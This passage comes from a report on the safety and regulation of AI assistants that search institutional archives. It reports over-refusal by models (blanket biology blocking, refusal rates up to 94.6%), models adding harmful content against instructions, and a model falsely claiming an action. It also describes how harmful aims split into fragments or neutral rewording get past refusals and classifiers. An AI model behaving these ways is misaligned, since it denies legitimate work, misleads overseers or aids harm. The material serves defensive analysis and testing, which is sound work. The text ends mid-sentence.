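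To tell an engineer from an employee who intends harm, the model needs evidence that differs between them. A careless employee might reveal their intent by asking how to avoid being noticed. But engineers also ask which faults the alarms would miss, because they have to look for those faults by hand. A careful employee can also split the question into small, unremarkable ones. Models are less likely to refuse a harmful aim when they have to infer it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that two safety-tuned versions of a small model handled every openly harmful request safely, but 18% and 45% of their responses were unsafe when the aim was scattered in fragments.

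Better evidence of an employee's purpose usually exists outside the conversation. For example, a plant could require an open work order for a piece of equipment before the assistant combines detailed records about it. An employee acting in bad faith may also have a genuine work order, but it would cover one pump rather than the whole plant.

### What retrieval does to safety training

A model that refuses dangerous requests in ordinary conversation may answer them when it is given documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once without documents and once with the five closest paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, and unsafe answers rose sharply.

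The researchers also checked whether the paragraphs themselves contained harmful answers and found none in 94.7% of cases. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
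| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Safe documents led to unsafe answers in two ways. Sometimes the model repurposed the text, as when it used an article on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. At other times it added harmful material from its own knowledge, although the researchers had told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to summarising sources because the task is too different from the situations covered in training.

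Gemma's low figures are misleading because it looked safe partly by being bad at using documents. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions that had answers in Wikipedia, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

These results don't directly measure the danger at a power plant, because the harmful questions covered 16 categories, including unauthorised legal advice and political campaigning, and the models are now old.

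The earlier study did not establish whether the documents supplied the harmful answers or their topic made the models less cautious. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these two explanations in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. Without documents, the models gave the correct harmful answer to 6–26% of the questions. When one of the documents contained the answer, the range was 41–91%. It was 4–19% with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and 0–3% with unrelated documents.

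For most of these models, then, the main danger was that the documents contained an answer they could copy. Qwen-2.5-7B was an exception, because documents on the topic made its responses more harmful even when they didn't contain the answer. In one case, it responded that the documents didn't contain what the user wanted, then supplied a method from memory. It had refused the same question when given no documents.

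An engineering archive is closest to the case where the documents contain the answer, since it holds details of the plant that the model could not have learned elsewhere. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that when the documents were unrelated to the request, many refusals came from a lack of information, with no sign that the model objected to the request. A supplier who demonstrates an assistant on harmless documents could therefore easily make it look safer than it will be with the real archive.

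Documents that warn against a harmful act can still make a model more likely to help with it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and scored the responses of eight open models from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 with no page and 2.66 with a relevant one. Pages that argued against the harmful act, including safety warnings, raised the average to 2.25. Irrelevant pages gave 1.72, about the same as no page. When the researchers masked the technical keywords in the warning pages, the models went back to refusing, which suggests that the topic had prompted them to use what they already knew.

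The average fell to 2.44 when the model fetched the page for a harmless reason before it received the harmful request. An archive assistant normally works in the worse order, receiving the request first and then searching.

Evidence about current commercial models is thin. Nawal and colleagues saw the effect of warning pages in all six closed models they tried, but it was tiny in three of them (0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet) and larger in two Gemini models (0.39 and 0.61). Newer versions of all these models have since been released. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. *WildSEEK* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that web search generally made them fail less often, but on measures such as flattering the user rather than helping someone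 do harm. The effect may well be small in the best models of late 2026, but an institution that runs a small open model on its own machines should expect it.

All three studies of harmful requests took place in laboratories. None reports a real case of an internal archive assistant helping someone cause physical harm, so they can't show how often this happens, if at all.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

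Because a model can become less reliable at refusing harmful requests, developers often add a classifier, a separate model that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to build one for nuclear topics. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compared it to a spam filter.

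NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without sharing classified information or users' conversations, the company wrote artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

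Those figures also reveal how the test was made up. With no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query, so if *w* is the share of prompts about weapons,

(1 − 0.948) × *w* = 1 − 0.962

and *w* is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake. The zero is encouraging, but it leaves room for a false alarm rate of a few per cent. At a nuclear plant where staff ask 5,000 questions a day, even 1% would mean 50 false alarms daily.

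When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well but gives no error rates for real use.

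The classifier wouldn't help much with the three people at the plant, because their question is about equipment failures, not weapons. A classifier for sabotage would be harder to build, because the questions of saboteurs and maintenance staff overlap much more.

Nawal and colleagues gave a general safety classifier both the request and the retrieved page. It blocked 86.1% of the pairs when the request was openly harmful, and none of 488 harmless pairs. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, it blocked only 35.0%. The classifier's decisions depended mostly on the wording of the request, which an employee acting in bad faith can choose.

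### Refusing the specialists

A developer can catch more harmful requests by blocking a broader range of questions, but this also blocks more legitimate specialists. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules and cut these handovers by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research, according to Anthropic.

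Institutions that build their own assistants may get outright refusals instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged prompts sent to Fable 5 by other software were refused outright unless the developer had set up a fallback to another model.

Developers set very different limits on what their models will answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology research prompts, which ranged from harmless to dual-use. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at separating risky prompts from harmless ones, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than earlier versions, and no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

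Frequent refusals could also make misuse harder to spot. Engineers whose questions are refused will learn to leave out the words that trigger refusals, and their questions will start to resemble those of someone hiding their intentions.

#### Models for classified work

Classified material makes the problem worse, since ordinary training may lead a model to stop when it sees a classification marking. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Anthropic said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Only people who work in classified environments could use them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

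An AI assistant can reasonably refuse less when other software already controls who can read each document. An analyst who has lawfully opened a classified report gains nothing from a model that won't discuss it. But the agency still has to enforce clearance and need-to-know when the system retrieves documents, and mistakes there matter more when the model is less likely to refuse.

Special access also depends on the supplier and its relations with the government. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to one of Anthropic's most capable models. An agency that builds its archive search around such a model needs a substitute ready in case it loses access.

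### Access for verified professionals

Developers have begun to offer programmes for specialists outside classified work, in which they check who the user is and relax the safeguards for those who qualify. Most of these programmes concern cybersecurity, where finding a weakness helps both defenders and attackers.

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Since 6 October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, each with less blocking and with the company's most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme is open to customers on paid plans, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* page. On 30 November, Anthropic extended it to verified US public-sector security teams in a government cloud run by Amazon. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector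 cyber defenders* (2026) says approved teams can use its Mythos model there even on work covered by US arms-export rules.

OpenAI's terms for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme sound stricter. Applicants must show government identification and describe their work. OpenAI approves particular accounts, which the customer may give only to its own staff who have a valid need. They may use the accounts only for authorised defensive work. OpenAI can withdraw access at any time without a refund. A separate government version also covers infrastructure that a government has validated as protected, but not a company's general security work.

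Life scientists have similar routes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professionals, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers a specialised biology model to vetted developers and US government partners.

These programmes add evidence about the person making a request, which helps when a model can't tell enough from the words alone. They are good at keeping out strangers, but the bad-faith employee has a genuine job, identification and reason to use the assistant, and so would pass every check that the engineer passes. Verifying the plant as a customer offers even less protection, since it covers everyone who works there.

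Verification may also conflict with confidentiality. A supplier needs some record to detect misuse. Anthropic required customers in an earlier version of its cyber programme to let it keep their data, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that all users of Fable 5 had to accept 30 days' retention. A plant like Diablo Canyon, which keeps its internal documents on site, could not easily agree to that. The programmes for cybersecurity professionals and life scientists are also not meant for an engineer who wants to discuss how pumps fail.

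### Handling the most hazardous documents

The plant can instead treat a small number of documents differently from the rest. Its own safety and security engineers would have to choose them, because how much a document adds to the risk depends on what else is in the archive. They then have four main options, which they can combine.

The simplest safeguard is to leave the documents out of the index. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models gave far fewer harmful answers when the document containing the answer was missing, even if others on the topic remained. Leaving documents out protects against bad-faith employees as well as contractors. But engineers lose the assistant's help with those documents, and copies in emails or old reports may stay in the index unless someone finds them.

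The model may also fill the gap with general information. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents whose search tool could decline to return results and explain why. On questions that had no answer, the explanation cut invented answers by 84% for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. It helped little with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory. For those two, the paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt. The test questions weren't dangerous, but the finding still matters for safety because an engineer might receive a plausible account of how such valves usually work and mistake it for the history of this one.

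A separate index on local machines, open to a few named people, keeps the assistant fully useful to them. Nothing goes to an outside company, and a mistake in the main index can't expose the documents. But the local index lacks the supplier's classifiers and misuse monitoring. The plant would probably run an open model there, and open models showed the largest effects in the tests by Nawal and colleagues. If one of the named people acts in bad faith, the assistant will help them as much as it helps the others. A local index therefore suits documents whose main danger is theft by outsiders.

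The assistant could also point to a document without summarising it. The engineer would see that a failure analysis exists and where it is, then open it in the ordinary document system, which checks permission again. The assistant would still help with the search, but it would not translate the material, fill in gaps or put it in order, which is the help that makes documents usable. An honest expert would spend a few extra minutes reading, and a newcomer would need much longer. This seems the best compromise for most hazardous documents.

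Giving users a pointer to a document instead of its text works only if software keeps the text out of the assistant's context. An agent that can open files might follow the pointer by itself, so the plant has to block that access. A user who can copy text from the document can also paste it back into the assistant. Titles need care too, because everyone who receives a pointer sees the document's title.

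With expert review, the assistant drafts an answer from the full documents, and a senior engineer reads it before the user does. The reviewer can notice that an answer goes well beyond what the job requires and phone the user to ask what it is for. No model in these tests had that option. But review is slow. If staff make 60 such requests a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviewer spends 15 hours a week on them. Review also works poorly at night, so the night shift needs direct access to the documents its emergency procedures rely on.

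The plant could let the assistant answer the question about long shutdowns from ordinary maintenance records, one system at a time, with pointers to the detailed failure analyses. An engineer who needs to compare systems across the whole plant would request a reviewed answer and explain that it is for the spare parts budget. An employee acting in bad faith could give the same explanation, but the colleague reviewing the request would know whether the plant is buying spare parts this year.

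## Rules for utilities, police and government agencies

The law already determines how a plant's assistant must handle some hazardous documents, including the security plan that appeared among the engineer's ten chunks. At a US nuclear plant, that plan is Safeguards Information, a legal category, so the plant must keep it out of any index that ordinary staff can search.

Regulators wrote most of the binding rules on internal records without considering AI assistants that search documents, so an institution must work out how the rules apply when it indexes a record, retrieves it for a user, sends it to an outside model provider or logs the event. Regulators and security bodies also publish advice, which an institution does not have to follow.

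### The electricity grid

Companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. CIP-004 and CIP-011 protect BES Cyber System Information (BCSI), which is information that could help someone break into or otherwise threaten the computers that run the bulk electric system (BES).

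The definition in NERC (2024) covers one kind of aggregation. It excludes single items that pose no threat by themselves, such as a device name or one IP address without context, but gives "collections of network addresses" as an example of BCSI. It sets no minimum size for a collection, which leaves the same difficulty as the list of missile silos. Suppose forty work orders each mention the address of a different relay, a device that trips a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. A utility might reasonably leave all forty unlabelled. An engineer who asks the assistant for every relay address at the substation then gets an unlabelled list that is probably BCSI.

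CIP-011-3 governs the index. Under Requirement R1, a utility must have a documented programme for identifying BCSI and handling it securely. *CIP-011-3 R1* (Mejia, 2026), a presentation for the body that enforces the standards in Texas, lists the requirement among the focus areas for this year's compliance checks. A columnist on Energy Central, a power-industry website, wrote that "BCSI is BCSI no matter where it is stored or used". On that reading, chunks cut from a protected drawing and copies kept in backups need the same protection as the drawing. It is less clear whether this applies to embeddings, but software can recover some text from them, so a cautious utility would protect them too.

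Requirement R6 of NERC's *CIP-004-7* governs who may read the text. A utility must authorise each person's access in advance, "based on need, as determined by the Responsible Entity" (the utility itself). It must check at least every 15 calendar months that everyone with access still needs it. When someone's employment ends, the utility must remove their access by the end of the following day.

The regular check should catch someone like the engineer who stayed in a project group for six years. But R6 sets no deadline for removing access when employees change jobs. Another part of the standard sets one, but it applies to access to the control computers, not to documents. An engineer who moves to the billing department could keep reading BCSI through the assistant for up to 15 months before the next required check.

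*The Lighthouse* (2022), a newsletter from the regional enforcement body ReliabilityFirst, describes access under R6 as access for an individual, "not a system". The account that builds the index therefore wouldn't need authorisation, but the administrators who can use that account would. If the assistant searches with the account's permissions, everyone who can question it probably needs authorisation too, because their login gives them the means to read whatever the account can read.

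Some people in the industry have suggested vetting AI agents as if they were employees. Another column on Energy Central opposes this, arguing that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. The columnist was mainly concerned with agents that control equipment, but the argument also applies to an agent that decides which protected files to open.

#### Sending protected information to an outside model

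R6 doesn't forbid a utility from using an outside provider. The drafting team explained in NERC (2021) that the requirement applies to each individual, whether or not they are an employee, rather than to the hiring company or the location of the infrastructure. A person counts as having access only if they can both obtain the information and use it. ReliabilityFirst compares encrypted files to a locked car parked on a street, which a thief can tow away but can't drive without the keys.

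This reasoning suits cloud storage much better than a language model, which has to process readable text. NERC's *Primer for Cloud and BCSI Protection* (2025), a draft of non-binding advice, acknowledges that encrypting BCSI while someone is using it "may not be practical or even an option", and suggests access controls instead. It also warns that a cloud company that shares control of the encryption keys may be able to read the files.

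If a model provider's engineers can read prompts, the utility would have to authorise each of them, review that authorisation every 15 months and find out within a day when one leaves. Few providers are likely to agree to that. Running the model on the utility's own hardware avoids the problem.

#### Logs and advice on AI

R6 doesn't require a log of what people read. A utility must keep its evidence of compliance for three calendar years, but that evidence can be a dated list of authorised people and the reasons they need access. *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element* (Barber, 2026) recommends auditing access logs as a best practice. A utility that ignored this advice could comply with R6 without knowing which drawings its assistant had shown to whom.

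Recent advice on AI adds little detail. Mejia's *Grid Transformation* advises utilities to consider reassessing their controls on BCSI when they adopt new technologies, but does not mention AI assistants. Wills's *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* summarises the US cybersecurity agency's principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Those principles apply only indirectly to archive search. NAES, a contractor to power plants, advises reviewing AI for document work under the same compliance rules as other tools that affect BCSI. This advice is sensible but not official.

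FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved revisions to the standards that make it easier for utilities to use virtual machines. The revisions are not a response to AI. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) counts eleven revised standards, which take effect in 2028.

### May a dispatcher's assistant index substation drawings?

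A grid dispatcher directs the switching of lines and equipment from a control room. If a transformer fails, the dispatcher might ask the assistant which breakers isolate it, which the substation's drawings show. The utility may index these drawings for the dispatcher, but it has to sort them first.

| Drawing | Is it BCSI? | Sensible handling |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of transformers, breakers and lines | Usually not, because it describes electrical equipment and not computers | Main index, open to dispatchers |
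| Control network diagram with device addresses | Yes, if R6 covers the substation's systems | Restricted index for people with an authorisation |
| Plan of electronic locks and alarm panels | Yes, if R6 covers the systems and the plan could help someone get past them | Leave it out of the dispatcher's assistant |
| Another company's drawing, held under a confidentiality agreement | Depends on its contents | Index it only if the agreement allows a copy |

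R6 covers information about control systems that the utility has rated high impact, and about medium-impact systems that other networks can reach. It may not cover the drawings of a small substation, even though they could be useful to a saboteur.

A second federal rule, FERC's regulation on critical energy infrastructure information (18 CFR 388.113), covers some of this gap. It protects detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack, and many electrical diagrams would qualify. But the regulation mainly governs information that FERC holds and releases under non-disclosure agreements. It doesn't cover how a utility stores its own originals, so the utility has to decide who may search the diagrams in the main index.

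The dispatcher needs the breaker diagram every night but rarely needs the network diagram, so the need test in R6 gives the same split as the table. R6 also lets a utility skip the advance authorisation in "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which include emergencies that threaten life or the grid. A duty manager could use this exception to let the dispatcher see one network diagram during a cyberattack. For that to work, the assistant's software must have a quick way to add the dispatcher to the list.

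An organization can correct permissions on time and still commit a breach if the assistant's index copies them too late. Suppose a dispatcher's employment ends on Monday and the deadline for removing access is the end of Tuesday. An administrator corrects the folder's access list at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, but the index copies permissions only at noon each day. The assistant would keep using the old list until noon on Wednesday, 12 hours after the deadline. Disabling the dispatcher's login on Monday prevents this.

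The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) rules on BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) make it hard for a utility to send a network diagram to an outside model, but they don't stop it from sending a breaker diagram. The simplest arrangement is to use a local model for both, which also keeps a misfiled drawing from being sent outside.

### Nuclear security plans

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stricter rules for Safeguards Information, which includes a site's physical security plan and details of its alarms and guard force. Under 10 CFR 73.22, readers must have had a background check and must need the information for their work. Plants must process it on stand-alone computers that aren't connected to any network unauthorised people can use.

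An assistant open to every engineer therefore can't hold the security plan, however good its permission filter is. The plant could run a second assistant on an isolated machine for cleared security staff. Sending the plan outside the plant requires NRC-approved encryption, and an ordinary commercial model would still have to decrypt the plan to read it. The regulation relies more on locked storage and isolation than on logging each access. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations, so a plant should check the current wording before it builds an assistant.

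Most of the failure analyses that worried the plant's engineers are probably not Safeguards Information, because they describe how equipment breaks rather than how guards protect it. The plant still has to decide for itself how to handle these analyses.

### American police

US police forces that use the FBI's databases must follow the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024). Version 6.1 took effect on 26 June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists its changes, which leave the main requirements on access and file logs unchanged from version 6.0. A force that misuses the records can lose access to the databases, and individuals can face criminal penalties, although the policy itself is not a statute.

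The policy protects data that the FBI provides, such as fingerprints and criminal histories. It does not cover a detective's own notes until the detective pastes in an entry from an FBI record. One case file can therefore contain both restricted and unrestricted text, and the indexing software has to apply the restriction to the right chunks.

Two provisions affect the index itself. Version 6.1 of the policy requires a force to document where it processes and stores this information, who has access, and any change of location. An index is a new location, so the force must document it. The policy also allows long-term storage of criminal histories only when they are "key elements" of case files or criminal record files. A force could argue that an index copy is part of the case file, but that argument is weaker if the index keeps the text after the file has closed.

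For retrieval, the policy requires least privilege for "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", which comes close to banning the confused deputy. An assistant that answers a patrol officer is a process acting for that officer, so it should have only the access that the officer's task requires. Forces must review privileges every year and notify account managers within one day when somebody's need-to-know changes. If a detective leaves an abuse inquiry on Friday, the force should therefore send a notice by Saturday, but the policy sets no equally short deadline for acting on it.

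The rules for using police records depend on purpose as well as rank. Officers may search the FBI's index of criminal histories only for an authorised purpose, and may use the results only in ways consistent with it. If an officer obtains a history for a burglary case and the assistant later retrieves it to answer a question about a noise complaint, the second use may break the rule, and an ordinary access-control list wouldn't catch it.

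An example in the policy also shows why the recipient matters. A resident asks the Springfield police whether a neighbour has an outstanding warrant. The search returns a warrant, which the police may disclose, and an entry in a restricted file of the Threat Screening Center, which they may not. The police tell the resident only about the warrant. An assistant that drafted this reply with the officer's permissions would have both entries in its context, and the restricted one would stay out of the reply only if the model omitted it or the officer removed it.

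A police force needs a formal agreement specifying security controls before it exchanges this information with an outside provider. Staff may use an external system only after the force has verified the system's controls or approved a processing agreement. Pasting a criminal history into a free public chatbot would meet neither requirement.

The police logging rule is the most demanding in the three sectors. Police forces must log every successful and unsuccessful attempt to access a file, directory "or other system resource", with the time, the outcome and the person's identity. They must review the logs weekly and normally keep them for at least a year. When an assistant reads a chunk from the index, nobody opens the original file, so the file log may not record the access. The phrase "other system resource" probably extends the logging duty to the index.

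### British police

In Britain the main binding rules are in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers personal data that police process for law enforcement. Under section 36, a force may reuse data from one law enforcement purpose for another only if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. An assistant that searches every case file makes such reuse routine, so a force should settle whether it meets these conditions before indexing the files. Section 59 requires a written contract with any company that processes the data on the force's behalf.

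Section 62 requires forces to log certain operations in automated systems, including consulting, disclosing and combining personal data. When an assistant joins a case note to a room booking and an expense entry, as it did with Daniel Rowe, the section doesn't forbid the combination, but the force arguably has to record it. The Act originally also required the log to show why someone had consulted the data, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that requirement.

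Two national documents give broader guidance, but neither settles whether a particular assistant may index an informant's file. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, published its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* in 2023, committing them to principles such as lawfulness, transparency and accountability. The College of Policing's code on police information and records management, from the same year, has more legal force because chief officers must have regard to it.

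Individual forces have written more specific rules. Avon and Somerset Police's *Acceptable use of Microsoft Copilot policy* applies to officers, staff, volunteers, partner agencies and contractors, any of whom might have a login. Kent Police chose not to connect Copilot to its policing systems, which is a strong control, but officers still have to judge which documents to attach.

### Government agencies

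US agencies treat much of their sensitive unclassified material as controlled unclassified information (CUI) under 32 CFR Part 2002. Federal systems that hold CUI, which would include an AI assistant's search index, need at least moderate confidentiality protection. Employees may share CUI only if doing so furthers a lawful government purpose.

The regulation defines that purpose as almost any activity within the government's legal authority, which is a weaker test than need-to-know. A Food and Drug Administration reviewer who asks Elsa about a rival company's manufacturing process might be comparing two safety problems or just be curious. An agency that wants its software to stop the curious reviewer has to set narrower permissions itself.

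The Privacy Act of 1974 is stricter about records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or number. An employee may see such a record only if they need it for their duties. The Act also requires agencies to keep an account of many disclosures, but it exempts these internal ones, so agencies don't have to list what an assistant has shown to staff under the Act. A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, told agencies to keep many security logs, which are used mainly to detect intruders, for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage.

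Two White House memoranda from April 2025 deal with AI directly. M-25-21 requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. An assistant that only finds documents may fall outside that category. M-25-22, on purchasing, requires contracts to bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. This protects the data from reuse outside the agency but doesn't limit which employees can retrieve it.

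The British government classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret and limits access within each level to people who need the information. Departments must follow this policy, though it is not a statute. Under the policy, a collection of records can need more protection than the individual records, and sometimes a higher classification. This gives a department grounds to restrict a search index more tightly than the files in it. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 adds general advice on security and human control.

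### Copilot at a Norwegian university

The Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, examined Microsoft 365 Copilot with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and published *Copilot through the lens of data protection* in 2024. The project applied an existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to an assistant that searches a whole institution's files.

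The authority's main practical conclusion was that an organisation must put its records in order before switching Copilot on. It advised organisations to find out what personal data they hold and who can reach it, to assess the risks beforehand, and to begin with a small group. Starting small is only a recommendation, but the GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people.

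The project also found a difficulty with Copilot's logs. They record employees' questions and Copilot's answers, which helps an investigator find out who saw what. But Norwegian employment rules restrict employers from monitoring how staff use electronic equipment, except to run the network or deal with security breaches. An employer that keeps the logs for security may not be free to use them to judge how hard people work. A police force or utility elsewhere may have no such rule, but its staff will probably still worry about being monitored this way.

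### Security advice about retrieval

General security bodies have written about the index more directly than the sector regulators have. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list for language models. It recommends permission-aware vector databases, strict separation between groups of users and detailed logs of retrieval. It also advises developers to review data when combining different sources. That review would catch a planning mistake, such as mixing personnel and engineering files, but not three records that reveal an informant only when someone asks a question that combines them.

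The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published joint design principles for systems based on language models in August 2025. The agencies assume that nobody should trust the model blindly, and they recommend least privilege, limits on inputs and outputs, isolation and monitoring. The experiments with permission lists support this advice.

The same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a set of control overlays for AI systems, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses. One would cover an organisation's own generative assistant. The FBI's police policy takes many of its controls, including the one on least privilege, from NIST's catalogue, so NIST's choices may eventually affect police forces too.

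### Which failures the rules cover

Most of these rules address wrong permissions, at least by requiring someone to review them. Under several, a collection can be more sensitive than its parts, but they contain little that software could apply while it writes an answer. None tests whether a reader would learn more from an answer than from its sources. Export controls come closest. Under 10 CFR Part 810, showing certain nuclear technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as sending it abroad. That test depends on the reader's nationality, so it wouldn't stop a citizen acting in bad faith.

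| Rule | Status | Wrong permissions | Aggregation | Dual-use synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3 | Binding | Review every 15 months | Partly: collections of network addresses | Silent |
| FERC's infrastructure information rule | Binding, mainly on information FERC holds or releases | Silent on a utility's own files | No general test | Protects design documents, but not new answers written from ordinary records |
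| Safeguards Information | Binding | Need-to-know and isolated computers | No general test | Silent outside physical security |
| FBI's CJIS policy | Binding on forces that use the data | Least privilege and a yearly review | Partly: counts data that identifies someone in combination as personal | Silent |
| UK Data Protection Act, Part 3 | Binding | General duty to keep data secure | Forces must log combinations | Silent |
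| Controlled unclassified information | Binding on US agencies | Lawful government purpose | No general test | Silent |
| US AI memoranda of April 2025 | Binding on US agencies | No specific rule | Silent | No specific rule |
| UK security classifications | Mandatory policy | Need-to-know | A collection may need more protection | Silent |
| Datatilsynet's work with NTNU | Advice on a binding law | Correct permissions before the rollout | No general test | Silent |
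| OWASP's 2025 list | Advice | Permission-aware index | Review combined data | Silent |
| French and German principles | Advice | Least privilege | No general test | No specific rule |

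## Testing the boundary and recording what was read

A utility can review its access lists on schedule and still run an assistant that doesn't enforce them. To check enforcement, testers have to question the assistant from accounts with different permissions and look at what reaches the model.

### A test with two accounts

Suppose testers at the plant create two accounts, A and B, that are identical except that A belongs to the group allowed to read security documents. They save a dummy guard schedule in the real security folder. It lists a guard change at 4:17 a.m. at "Korvanta", an invented name for a storeroom that doesn't exist. Both accounts then ask when the guard changes at Korvanta. A should get the answer, and B should get nothing from the document.

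The facts have to be invented because real ones may already be in a model's training data. If B's answer includes 4:17, the text almost certainly came from the archive. The storeroom has to be invented too, or an engineer who came across the schedule might act on it.

The testers should check A's result first. If the search can't find the schedule for A, its absence from B's results doesn't show whether the permission check works. Zhao and Lin took a similar precaution with DeputyBench. They ran a scripted solution through each task to confirm that the authorized work was possible, and used software to check that both versions gave the agent the same starting inputs.

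The same two accounts can test several other failures.

| Test | What the testers do | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| One permission differs | Ask the same question from A and B | The document enters A's context but not B's |
| Revoked access | Remove A from the group and repeat the question every hour, in the old conversation and in a new one | No text from the document after the institution's deadline |
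| Deleted file | Delete the document, question A again, and inspect the index and its backups | No text in the context, and no embedding left after the promised date |
| Follow-up questions | Give a person using B twenty questions, each based on the earlier replies | No invented facts, and no sign that the document exists |
| Authorized work | Ask for a briefing from A, based on the document | A complete briefing |

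The follow-up questions are mainly meant to find ways around the filter, such as a title in a citation or a summary that A saved in a shared folder.

The testers need a copy of everything the software put in the model's context, because B's answer may leave out a document the model read. They should count that as a failure, as DeputyBench does.

They should also report leaks and wrongly blocked requests separately. Suppose that in 200 pairs of questions, B never gets the document and A gets it 150 times. The assistant would be correct on 87.5% of all 400 questions, even though it failed a quarter of the legitimate requests. An assistant that refused every request would still score 50%.

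Software can reliably search the context for "Korvanta", but the answer is harder to check because the model may paraphrase, for example by writing "shortly after four". Liu and colleagues found that a program looking for short exact answers caught only 51.8% of the responses that human readers judged to have given the content away. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the answers. The refusals need reading too, because a model can pass for the wrong reason. Siu and colleagues give the example of a model that avoids a forbidden action but falsely claims to have taken it.

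*Mind the Hook* (2026), an audit of privacy defences for retrieval systems, used a planted marker word to check its automatic measure of leaks. This check could confirm the measure only for email, and the paper cautions against treating the other comparisons as validated leak estimates. According to the audit's run logs, the email collection was also synthetic, because the software had failed to find a real dataset and generated text instead. Testers should confirm which documents a test used before they trust its result.

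### No leaks in 1,000 questions

To estimate the leak rate in daily use, the testers can draw 1,000 questions at random from those staff have asked, rerun each with the permissions of the person who asked it, and check whether any forbidden chunk entered the context. Dummy documents can't measure this rate, because staff never ask about Korvanta.

Suppose they find none. If a fraction *p* of all queries leaks, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest leak rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

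(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. If staff ask 20,000 questions a day, that is

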